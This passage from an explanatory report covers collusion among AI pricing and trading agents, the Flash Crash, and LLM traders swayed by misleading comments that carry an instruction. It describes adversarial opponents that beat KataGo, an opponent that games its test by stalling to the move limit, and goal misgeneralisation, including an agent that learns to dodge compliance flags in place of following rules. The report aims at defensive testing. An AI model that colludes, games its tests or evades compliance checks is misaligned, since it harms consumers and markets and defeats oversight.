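The term with β is selection, which favours strategies with a high estimated payoff V. The term with γ is perturbation, which adds a random shock ξ scaled by γσₖ. The terms with μ are innovation, which moves the shares part of the way towards a randomly drawn mix m. The researchers set β to 2 and μ to 0.05.

Suppose two strategies each have half the capital and their payoffs are 0.1 and 0, with no random shocks and with m an even split. Selection raises the better strategy's share to 55.0%, and innovation brings it back to 54.7%. If the advantage lasts, that share eventually settles at about 88%, whereas without innovation it would approach 100%.

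Innovation in this sense only moves capital back to strategies already on the list. The researchers leave the evolution of new strategies to future work. If the bank built a fraud simulator the same way, the bank would see criminals return to old tactics but would never see the first fraud through a new digital wallet.

The researchers removed each term in turn to find out what it did.

| Version | Average share of the leading strategy | Changes of leader |
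|---|---|---|
| Full model | 34% | 4 |
| Without selection | 7% | 14 |
| Without innovation | 53% | 1 |
| Without perturbation | 38% | 3 |

Without selection, each of the 18 strategies keeps a share close to 5.6%, which is an even split. Without innovation, two language-model traders quickly take over. The lead in this market therefore depends partly on the innovation parameter μ, which nobody has measured in a real market.

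Rankings also changed with market conditions. The leading strategy had an average share of 45% in a simulation of the rising market from October 2024 to July 2025, compared with 24% in a simulation of the falling market from January to October 2022. Language-model traders generally ranked high in both, but a forecasting network called Informer beat two of them in the rising market, and a reinforcement learner beat two of them in the falling one. A burst of artificial good news spread capital over more strategies, while a burst of bad news concentrated it in two language-model traders.

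These results fit the paper's claim that a strategy's success depends on its competitors, but they do not isolate that effect. The researchers changed the news, the market phase and the rules for moving capital, but did not compare runs that differed only in which competitors took part. The fund would need that comparison, and could make it by swapping the trend followers for copies of its own model, repeating the runs with the same news and random draws, and seeing how its losses change.

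Other results show that this market is far from a real one. On the simulated day of 7 July 2025, the forecasting network TimeMixer gained 674%, if the figure follows the paper's definition of return. Fifteen of the 18 strategies lost between 43% and 92%. One reinforcement learner that lost 89% has a Sharpe ratio of 13.4, although such a large loss should normally make the ratio negative. Traders also paid 0.5% on each trade, far more than a fund would normally pay to trade shares in a large American company.

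The researchers checked that moderate changes to the settings left the general patterns intact, and that their simulated market produced more extreme gains and losses than two other simulators. That is a fair check of robustness, but they did not calibrate the parameters to a specific market or include figures from a real market in their comparison. The narrow ranges around their averages reflect only the random draws within one model. If the fund ran its own model 128 times in the simulated market without a breach, it could put the risk of a breach below about 2.3%, but only for that market.

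### High prices without an agreement

A system can pass its own test and still contribute to a harm that appears only when it interacts with other systems. Suppose two shops each use software to set prices. Each program, tested against a competitor that doesn't adapt, finds sensible prices and breaks no rule. Together, the two programs may keep prices high, so customers pay more.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let two programs set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimate of the total future profit from choosing price a in situation s. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

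Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on future profit, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the prices the program could charge next. The situation consists of the prices both firms charged in the previous round, so a program can learn to keep its price high as long as its rival does and to cut it when the rival cuts.

The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the possible gain from collusion. For example, if two firms would earn £100 each under competition and £150 each by acting as a monopoly, they would typically earn £135 to £145 each with these programs.

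High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back over the next few rounds. The threat of this punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels hold together. A developer can run the same check on any pricing system in a simulated market.

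The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn in the main setting. That would be more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Firms could train the programs in a simulator beforehand, but the programs might then face unfamiliar rivals. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that the stability of high prices depends on timing and on what the firms can observe.

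Language models can set prices without the long training that older pricing programs needed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists that training and weakness against exploitative competitors as practical barriers for the older programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave the pricing decisions to agents built on language models such as GPT-4. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went, so a developer could not rule out the problem by reading the prompt.

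Later experiments extend the result to other settings. Trivedi and colleagues cite one in which language-model agents selling several goods divided the markets among themselves. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited biases in the language models shopping for consumers. Consumers were left worse off, even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

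### Collusion among traders

The fund has a similar problem if it trades on private information. Trading aggressively moves the price and reveals what the fund knows, so informed traders would all earn more if they all held back. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a market with Q-learning traders, which learned to hold back without any agreement, communication or intent.

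Goldstein (2026) describes two routes to this result, called "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the first, there is little random trading, so the programs can tell from the price whether one of them has stopped cooperating. They learn to trade cautiously and to respond aggressively to a suspicious price movement, which resembles the punishment in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

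When there is a lot of random trading, the price is no longer clear evidence of cheating, but the programs' learning is biased. Suppose an aggressive order earns £10 on average, with widely varying results, and a cautious one earns a steady £8. If a few aggressive orders happen to lose £40, the program's estimate for them falls below £8 and it stops placing them, so it never collects the results that would correct the estimate. Lucky results do less lasting damage, because the program keeps using an option it overrates and soon discovers its true value. If all the programs abandon aggressive orders, they all earn more.

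The difference matters for a test because more experimentation could correct the second kind of error but would not necessarily stop a program that has learned to punish its rivals. In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less information. In later work by the same three economists, traders that could plan ahead pushed prices up together and then sold together, causing bubbles and then sudden reversals.

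Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues themselves deny existed. The objection is reasonable and may matter in court, but it does not affect the measured profits or the damage to the market. Goldstein instead concludes from the lack of an agreement that rules written to detect communication and shared intent may miss what algorithms do.

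The harder dispute is whether any of this happens outside simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. Goldstein notes that data on real AI traders are hard to get.

There is more evidence about shops. Research reviewed in *Institutional AI* finds that automatic repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, but that does not show that repricing raises prices. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, and they could not see what the software had learned. The higher margins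 are what we would expect from algorithmic collusion, but the study does not identify the mechanism that raised them.

A pricing system that colludes looks excellent when judged by its owner's profits. The test therefore has to compare the prices customers pay with the competitive price in the same simulated market.

### Crowded trades and August 2007

Traders can also cause harm together without trying to influence one another. Suppose four funds own the same shares, and their rules are to sell all of them if the price falls by 5%, 6%, 8% and 10% respectively. Each fund's sale pushes the price down by another two percentage points. A 5% fall would therefore lead all four to sell, and the total fall would be 13%.

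| Event | Total fall in price |
|---|---|
| Bad news arrives | 5% |
| Fund A sells | 7% |
| Fund B sells | 9% |
| Fund C sells | 11% |
| Fund D sells | 13% |

If each fund tests its rule alone against the same 5% fall, only fund A sells, and no fund loses more than about 6%. When the funds trade in the same market, they drive the price down by 13%, and fund D, which sells last, loses about 12%. If fund D had a 10% loss limit, it would pass its own test but breach the limit in the shared market, because of rules that each looked prudent alone.

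Something similar seems to have happened to real funds in August 2007. Many used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that their returns would not depend on the market's direction. In the second week of the month, several suffered extraordinary losses within a few days. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructs the episode by simulating a simple strategy that buys recent losers and bets against recent winners.

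The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. Funds of this kind borrowed heavily to increase their returns. If borrowing multiplied each daily result by four, a fund would have lost about 25% over the first three days. A fund that had to sell on Thursday missed Friday's gain, which recovered much of the loss for funds that kept their positions.

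Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. In their account, these sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold as well. The rapid recovery supports this, because price changes caused by bad news about the companies would not normally have reversed by Friday. But the evidence is indirect, since it comes from a simulated strategy and public prices, and it does not show who sold or why.

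A backtest leaves out crowding. To test for it, the fund has to add other investors with the same positions to its simulation, force one of them to sell, and repeat this with more and more money in the same trade.

### The Flash Crash

The crash of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly automated traders can affect one another even if they follow different rules. American share prices fell steeply within minutes, taking the Dow Jones index to about 9% below its previous close, and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts the temporary loss in market value at nearly $1 trillion.

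Investigators at the two American market regulators traced much of the fall to one automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would sell 900, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would sell 4,500.

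This rule assumes that high volume means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, and the selling program could respond by selling faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

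*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. The market could fail without any of these programs malfunctioning. A backtest of the selling program would have missed the feedback between its sales and trading volume.

The causes remain in dispute. The futures exchange denied that the large order was to blame, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers disagree about how much his orders mattered. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), agent-based models support the leading explanation, though this shows only that the explanation is possible.

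The trading records only partly fit Ross and colleagues' description of the event as algorithms with similar rules acting in unison. The high-frequency traders resembled one another, but the decisive interaction seems to have been between them and a selling program with quite different rules. A fund that checked only whether its competitors' models resembled its own would not have tested for that interaction.

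### When many traders use similar models

Language models may create a new kind of crowding, because a few companies supply most of them and train them on overlapping data. Ross and colleagues separate each trader's order into a part that moves the price towards the share's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out as the number of traders grows. If they are correlated, some of the error stays. For N traders whose remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average remainder is

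(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The second term does not contain N, so adding traders cannot reduce it.

To estimate ρ, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. By this formula, ten such models protect against error only as well as 1.9 independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites an even lower figure from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

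Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several suppliers does not address the main cause of the problem.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, both of which varied between scenarios. Two good models may agree because they respond correctly to the same useful information. Weaker models may give more erratic answers, which lowers their correlation even if they share biases.

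The market simulations show when agreement among agents is helpful or harmful. Each simulation combined random traders with copies of a single language model. The true value of the share began at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. When the agents received an accurate but noisy estimate of this value, the price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of language-model traders increased.

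The researchers then gave every agent eight comments a round. In one version the comments were ordinary market talk, and in the other all eight said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. The table shows how often the agents' orders moved the price towards the true value when no random traders were left.

| Model | Ordinary comments | Misleading comments |
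|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

With misleading comments, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models on the benchmarks that Ross and colleagues used, did worst. That fits their argument, but three models and three runs per setting are too few to establish that more capable models generally do worse. The comments also contained an instruction, so part of the result may come from the models following it. Real news is rarely so unanimous, though someone manipulating the market might try to make it look that way.

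The simulations never mixed different language models, so they do not show whether variety would have reduced the damage. *Machine Spirits* (2026) did mix them, in a study of 15 language models trading in simulated asset markets. The mixed markets could behave very differently from one another even without an outside shock, and a single average agent did not capture this variation. Some agents made prices more volatile while raising their own profits. Variety therefore does not guarantee stability, and a fund cannot replace a mixed population in its tests with many copies of one typical trader.

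People are also an imperfect substitute for language-model traders in a test. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports a standard market experiment in which buyers and sellers make open offers. Groups of people usually reach the competitive price in such experiments, but markets of language-model agents did not get as close to it. The agents' behavior also varied considerably by model and by whether they were buying or selling.

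Trading models may be similar in ways that are hard to see before a crisis. Qiu and Han distinguish between models that make similar forecasts and models that represent the market in similar ways internally. Two models could disagree on most days because they weigh the same features differently, and then make the same mistake when those features stop being informative. Qiu and Han propose comparing two groups of traders. Forecasts would differ by the same average amount within each group, but internal representations would be similar in one group and varied in the other. They expect the two groups to behave alike in calm markets, and traders in the first group to start acting like one another under stress. This is a hypothesis, but the experiment would separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of similar forecasts, which ordinary correlations can't do.

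Nobody has yet shown that shared language models caused a crash in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats simultaneous selling by similar agents as a plausible risk. Ross and colleagues' evidence comes from a simplified market with a single stock, and they note that strategic adaptation and links between assets could make the effects stronger or weaker in practice.

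The fund can still measure its own exposure. It can give its model and the main commercial models the same few hundred scenarios, including crises and misleading news, and compare the orders they would place. If the models nearly always sell together in a crisis, the fund's simulated market should contain many traders that sell at the same time. The fund would have to guess how much real money follows such models, but regulators could find out by asking firms which models they use and how much money they trade with them.

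## Testing the system against an opponent trained to beat it

The traders in a simulated market pursue their own profits, so they may never find a weakness that would ruin the fund's model. A determined rival would look for one, just as criminals look for gaps in a bank's fraud filter. Training such an opponent is the most direct way to learn what it could do.

### Good on average, bad at worst

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a draw earns nothing. Past opponents played scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Always playing rock would have earned, on average,

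½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25 a round.

More records of the same opponents would only make this figure more precise. But if the opponents notice and switch to paper, always playing rock earns −1 in every round. Choosing each of the three moves with equal probability earns 0 on average whatever the opponents do.

As a compromise, a player can play rock in a random fifth of the rounds and choose among the three moves with equal probability in the rest. On average, this earns 0.05 a round against the past opponents and loses at most 0.2 a round against better-prepared ones.

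A system can also lose far more to the best possible opponent than to a strong one. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a standard learning program to play Leduc, a very small form of poker. A much better program won about 0.7 chips a game against it, but the best possible opponent would have won about 2.4, slightly more than against a player who chose moves at random.

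### Exploitability and the minimax guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let v(π, ρ) be the average payoff of policy π against an opponent with policy ρ. The value of the game is

v* = max over π of min over ρ of v(π, ρ) = min over ρ of max over π of v(π, ρ).

The first expression is the best average that a player can guarantee when the opponent knows their policy and responds to it. In the second, the opponent commits first. The minimax theorem states that the two are equal. A policy that guarantees v* is a minimax policy, and the exploitability of any other policy is how far it can fall short:

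exploitability of π = v* − min over ρ of v(π, ρ).

In rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, while choosing each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. Researchers usually average exploitability over both players to get a figure for the whole game.

A minimax policy earns at least v* on average against every opponent. This holds even if the opponent has read the policy's code and remembers every earlier round, as long as it can't predict the policy's random choices. Such a guarantee would be useful for judging safety because it requires no forecast of what opponents will do.

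Choosing evenly guarantees breaking even on average, but it also gains nothing against the past opponents who overplayed scissors. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent to profit from weak players and then tests it against an equilibrium player. In Leduc poker, the agent came close to breaking even. This is a weak test of its safety, because always playing rock also breaks even against someone who chooses evenly, and the weakness of that strategy appears only against an opponent who looks for it.

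In small games, a computer can find exactly which opponent would do best against a given system. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, on the grounds that tests against fixed opponents can give brittle agents high scores. According to Timbers and colleagues, the calculation is barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, whereas Go has about 10¹⁷⁰.

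In larger games, testers freeze the policy and train an opponent against it. The frozen policy is part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response. If the trained opponent wins 0.6 more per round than the limit set by v*, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.6, and it could be higher because a better opponent might exist.

Exploitability alone is a crude measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to learn the exploit.

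Training against varied opponents helps, but may not help enough. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against a changing population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone. But an opponent trained until it stopped improving still won more than half its games against each of them.

### More players and shared interests

With three players, an equilibrium policy can lose badly even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them £1. If all three choose at random, they break even on average and none of them can gain by changing alone. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs half the time and loses an average of £1 a round. The two could have learned to do this separately, without any agreement, like the pricing programs that learned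 to keep prices high. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) concludes that in games with more than two players, equilibrium strategies give no meaningful guarantee against opponents who are not playing an equilibrium.

Shared interests cause a different problem, which *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) illustrates with a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers opera and the other football. An evening together is worth 3 to the one whose preferred event they attend and 2 to the other, while an evening apart is worth nothing to either. Going to the opera together is one equilibrium, and going to the football together is another. If each follows the equilibrium they like better, they spend the evening apart and get nothing. The opera lover could have guaranteed an average of 1.2 by choosing the opera with probability 2/5. *How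 damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that, in general, equilibrium play is sure to match this guaranteed level only if the players coordinate on the same equilibrium.

Most markets have many participants, and their interests partly coincide. Both sides can gain from a trade, and nearly everyone can lose in a crash. A rival who buys just ahead of the fund's Monday orders is close to a zero-sum opponent, as is a criminal who steals from the bank. But when the bank blocks an honest customer, it loses money that no criminal gains. The bank and the fund can still train opponents to find bad outcomes, but they can't rely on an equilibrium policy to limit their losses.

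When the opponent and the system share some interests, what the opponent is rewarded for also matters. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), agents had to collect coins together. An adversary rewarded only for its partner's failure collected no coins, so every policy scored zero and the test could not distinguish between them. An adversary restricted to rational play found a real weakness in one policy, which expected others always to pass it clockwise. The fund should therefore usually reward a trained rival for its own profit. It would need a rival trained only to harm it only if someone might accept losses to ruin it.

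### The Go experiments

Go seems to favour a robust system because it is a two-player zero-sum game and the best programs are far stronger than most human players. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, score by enclosing territory and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. More search steps, called visits, make it stronger.

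Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained opponents against it. The opponents could make only legal moves and could not see KataGo's weights, but they could query its network about any position and use the answer to predict its reply. They started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever they won often enough.

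The first opponent was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second opponent against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. This opponent places a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the opponent won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Against the unrepaired version at 10 million visits,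 which can take over an hour a move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

Training this opponent took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, by the original estimate. The opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the opponent plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, so no ranking by strength can represent all three results.

Other Go programs had the weakness too. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the opponent's games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program a head start of nine stones. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so years of use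 without a known failure were poor evidence that the program could not fail.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the opponent trained to beat the earlier KataGo won none of 50 games, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the updated KataGo. It learned to use a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

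*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. The table shows the compute used to train each opponent, including any earlier opponent it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the program it was tested against.

| Program tested | Opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Training cost |
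|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Fresh opponent | 512 | 81% | 5% |
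| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it from recapturing. After KataGo's developer added positions from both December attacks to its training, the gift attack won none of 200 games and the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Another round of training for the attacker produced an opponent that won 75% of its games. This round took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used for KataGo.

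For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and repair nine times. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents it had trained against. But the ninth opponent, trained after the last repair, won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits. Another opponent, which had never played the intermediate versions, also found a form of the ring attack, though its win rate dropped from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

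The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates a position by combining local patterns and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead, but it also lost to the ring attack. Training its opponent took more compute than training the program, but only because the program's training was short.

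The network type is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, likewise says that such rings are rare in self-play, and that a single trained opponent finds one or two flaws but misses many others.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The opponents also had unlimited practice against a frozen copy. Criminals who practise on a bank's live filter lose money when they fail and may give themselves away, although they could avoid both problems by practising on a leaked copy or a similar public model. In other respects, a Go program is easier to defend than a bank's filter, because there are few legal moves and a better defence doesn't inconvenience honest customers. Amateurs can stop these attacks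 almost every time, for example by capturing the inner group before the ring closes.

Defences for language models, too, look stronger than they are when they are tested only on known attacks, so *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also tests its defence against attackers that adapt.

### Later work

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board. On 24 recorded games of the ring attack, this lowered the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, the recorded attack could not adapt to the new network. KataGo's own repairs did even better against old opponents, but retrained opponents then beat them.

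*Search-contempt* (2025) addresses the suspected cause more directly. It changes self-play so that the program seeks out positions its network misjudges, such as a lost position it rated as even. The paper's main aim is to reduce the compute needed for training, so someone would still have to train a new opponent against the resulting program to find out whether the method removes the weakness.

The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Repairing the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the repaired network, then found a different weakness.

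In August 2026 KataGo itself moved to a transformer design, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger. The attacks by Wang, Tseng and their colleagues all predate this change. The new design may not be enough by itself to prevent such attacks, since the earlier transformer program was also defeated, but only training a new opponent against it could show whether it is.

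Ordinary matches cannot show whether a system will hold up against an opponent trained to beat it. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and tried to protect it by keeping the game simple (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Yet a much weaker player who knew the ring attack had beaten an older version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start.

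### Running the test

The bank should freeze the exact system it plans to deploy, including the thresholds and rules around the model. An opponent trained against the model alone might exploit a risk score that the bank never acts on, or miss a gap in the rules.

The bank then decides what the opponent can do, what it can observe and what it gains. For example, the opponent could choose the size and timing of simulated payments, see which ones go through, and earn what it steals minus the cost of failed attempts. The bank could also let it see the filter's scores. Real criminals can't see these scores, but they have more time than the bank's testers.

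The budget needs to be fixed in advance, in computing time and in trial payments, so that nobody can stop the search when it suits them. Part of it should go to training several opponents from different starting points, because one opponent may keep refining its attack on the first weakness it finds. Searches that use less of the budget can add coverage. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks for situations where a policy goes wrong and doesn't need to train an opponent to find them.

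Testers also have to check that the opponent is exploiting a weakness in the system rather than a flaw in the test. While Tseng and colleagues were training the gift attack, their opponent learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, where an unfinished position might count as a win. It did this in 59% of games. The share fell to 22% when the researchers counted such games as losses, and to zero when they penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses. Similarly, a rival trained against the fund might profit from a bug in the simulated exchange.

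After a successful attack, the bank repairs the filter and checks that it still handles ordinary payments correctly and stops the old opponents. It then trains new opponents against the repaired version, some continuing from the old ones and some from scratch, since both kinds succeeded in Go. The bank should base its deployment decision on the results of this last attack, and if it changes the filter again, it needs to run another attack. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, attacks took 18 times as much computation as repairs, so a team that reserves most of its computation for repairs will probably test too little.

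### What a failed search proves

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but the system may still have one if the attack fails, because an opponent trained with a different method, budget or starting point might have found it.

An opponent's failure to beat a system can mislead testers. Against the version of KataGo that had been repaired nine times, the fresh opponent stopped improving and could not win at 8,192 visits. A tester who had trained only that opponent might have concluded that more search made KataGo safe, but the retrained ring attack won 42% of games against the same version at eight times as many visits. An opponent whose training has stalled may also be about to succeed. The original ring opponent made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high visits.

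The upper limit on the rate of harm calculated from harmless trials doesn't help here either, because it applies only to the opponent in those trials, and a different opponent might beat the system in nine games out of ten.

A failed search is still useful for comparing versions. If a given budget was enough to beat last year's filter but not this year's, this year's is probably harder to beat by that method. The bank can also compare the budget with what criminals stand to gain. Suppose its testers spend £2 million without finding a weakness, and a gang could steal at most £100,000 before the bank noticed. A gang that expected to spend as much as the testers would have no reason to try.

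However, the gang might have a better method, or might use the same exploit against many banks. It might also copy an exploit that someone else discovered. The first ring attack on KataGo took more than 2,200 GPU-days to develop, but a person then learned it by studying the games.

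## Checking whether aims and restraints hold in new conditions

A trader in a simulated market has whatever goal a programmer gave it. The value investors in Scholl and colleagues' market are programmed to buy cheap shares, and they keep that aim however much prices and competitors change, even if the strategy stops being profitable. Market models therefore offer little help in checking whether a learned system still has the aim its developers intended.

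Developers set a learned system's aim only indirectly, by choosing what to reward, and training adjusts the system until it earns high rewards. Suppose the fund trains an AI agent to trade within its rules, and penalises it whenever the compliance software flags a trade. The agent might learn to keep to the rules, or it might learn to avoid flags. As long as the software catches every breach, both aims lead to the same trades. If the fund later starts trading on a foreign exchange that the software doesn't cover, only an agent that learned to keep to the rules will still do so there.

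### How an agent can learn the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

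The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues consider pursuing the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent system mostly causes accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to reach much worse outcomes.

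Their formal definition treats the goal as something to infer from behaviour:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

Here R is a possible goal, η(R) is how plausible it was beforehand, τ is the path the agent took, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. Suppose "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" seem equally plausible at first. An agent with either goal would take the same path through the training levels, so the odds are still even after 100,000 levels. Now suppose the coin is in the middle of a level and the agent runs past it. If an agent pursuing the coin would do that 5% of the time and one heading for the end would do it 90% of the time, the probability that this agent is heading for the end rises from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

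The definition also requires that the agent earns little reward in the new conditions, and that its path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than the output of an arbitrary policy. The full calculation is impractical for a neural network playing CoinRun, so Langosco and colleagues carried it out only in a small grid world. The same behaviour can also fit several goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and it took further experiments to show that "move right" was the better explanation.

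A test score alone can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid lava and monsters.

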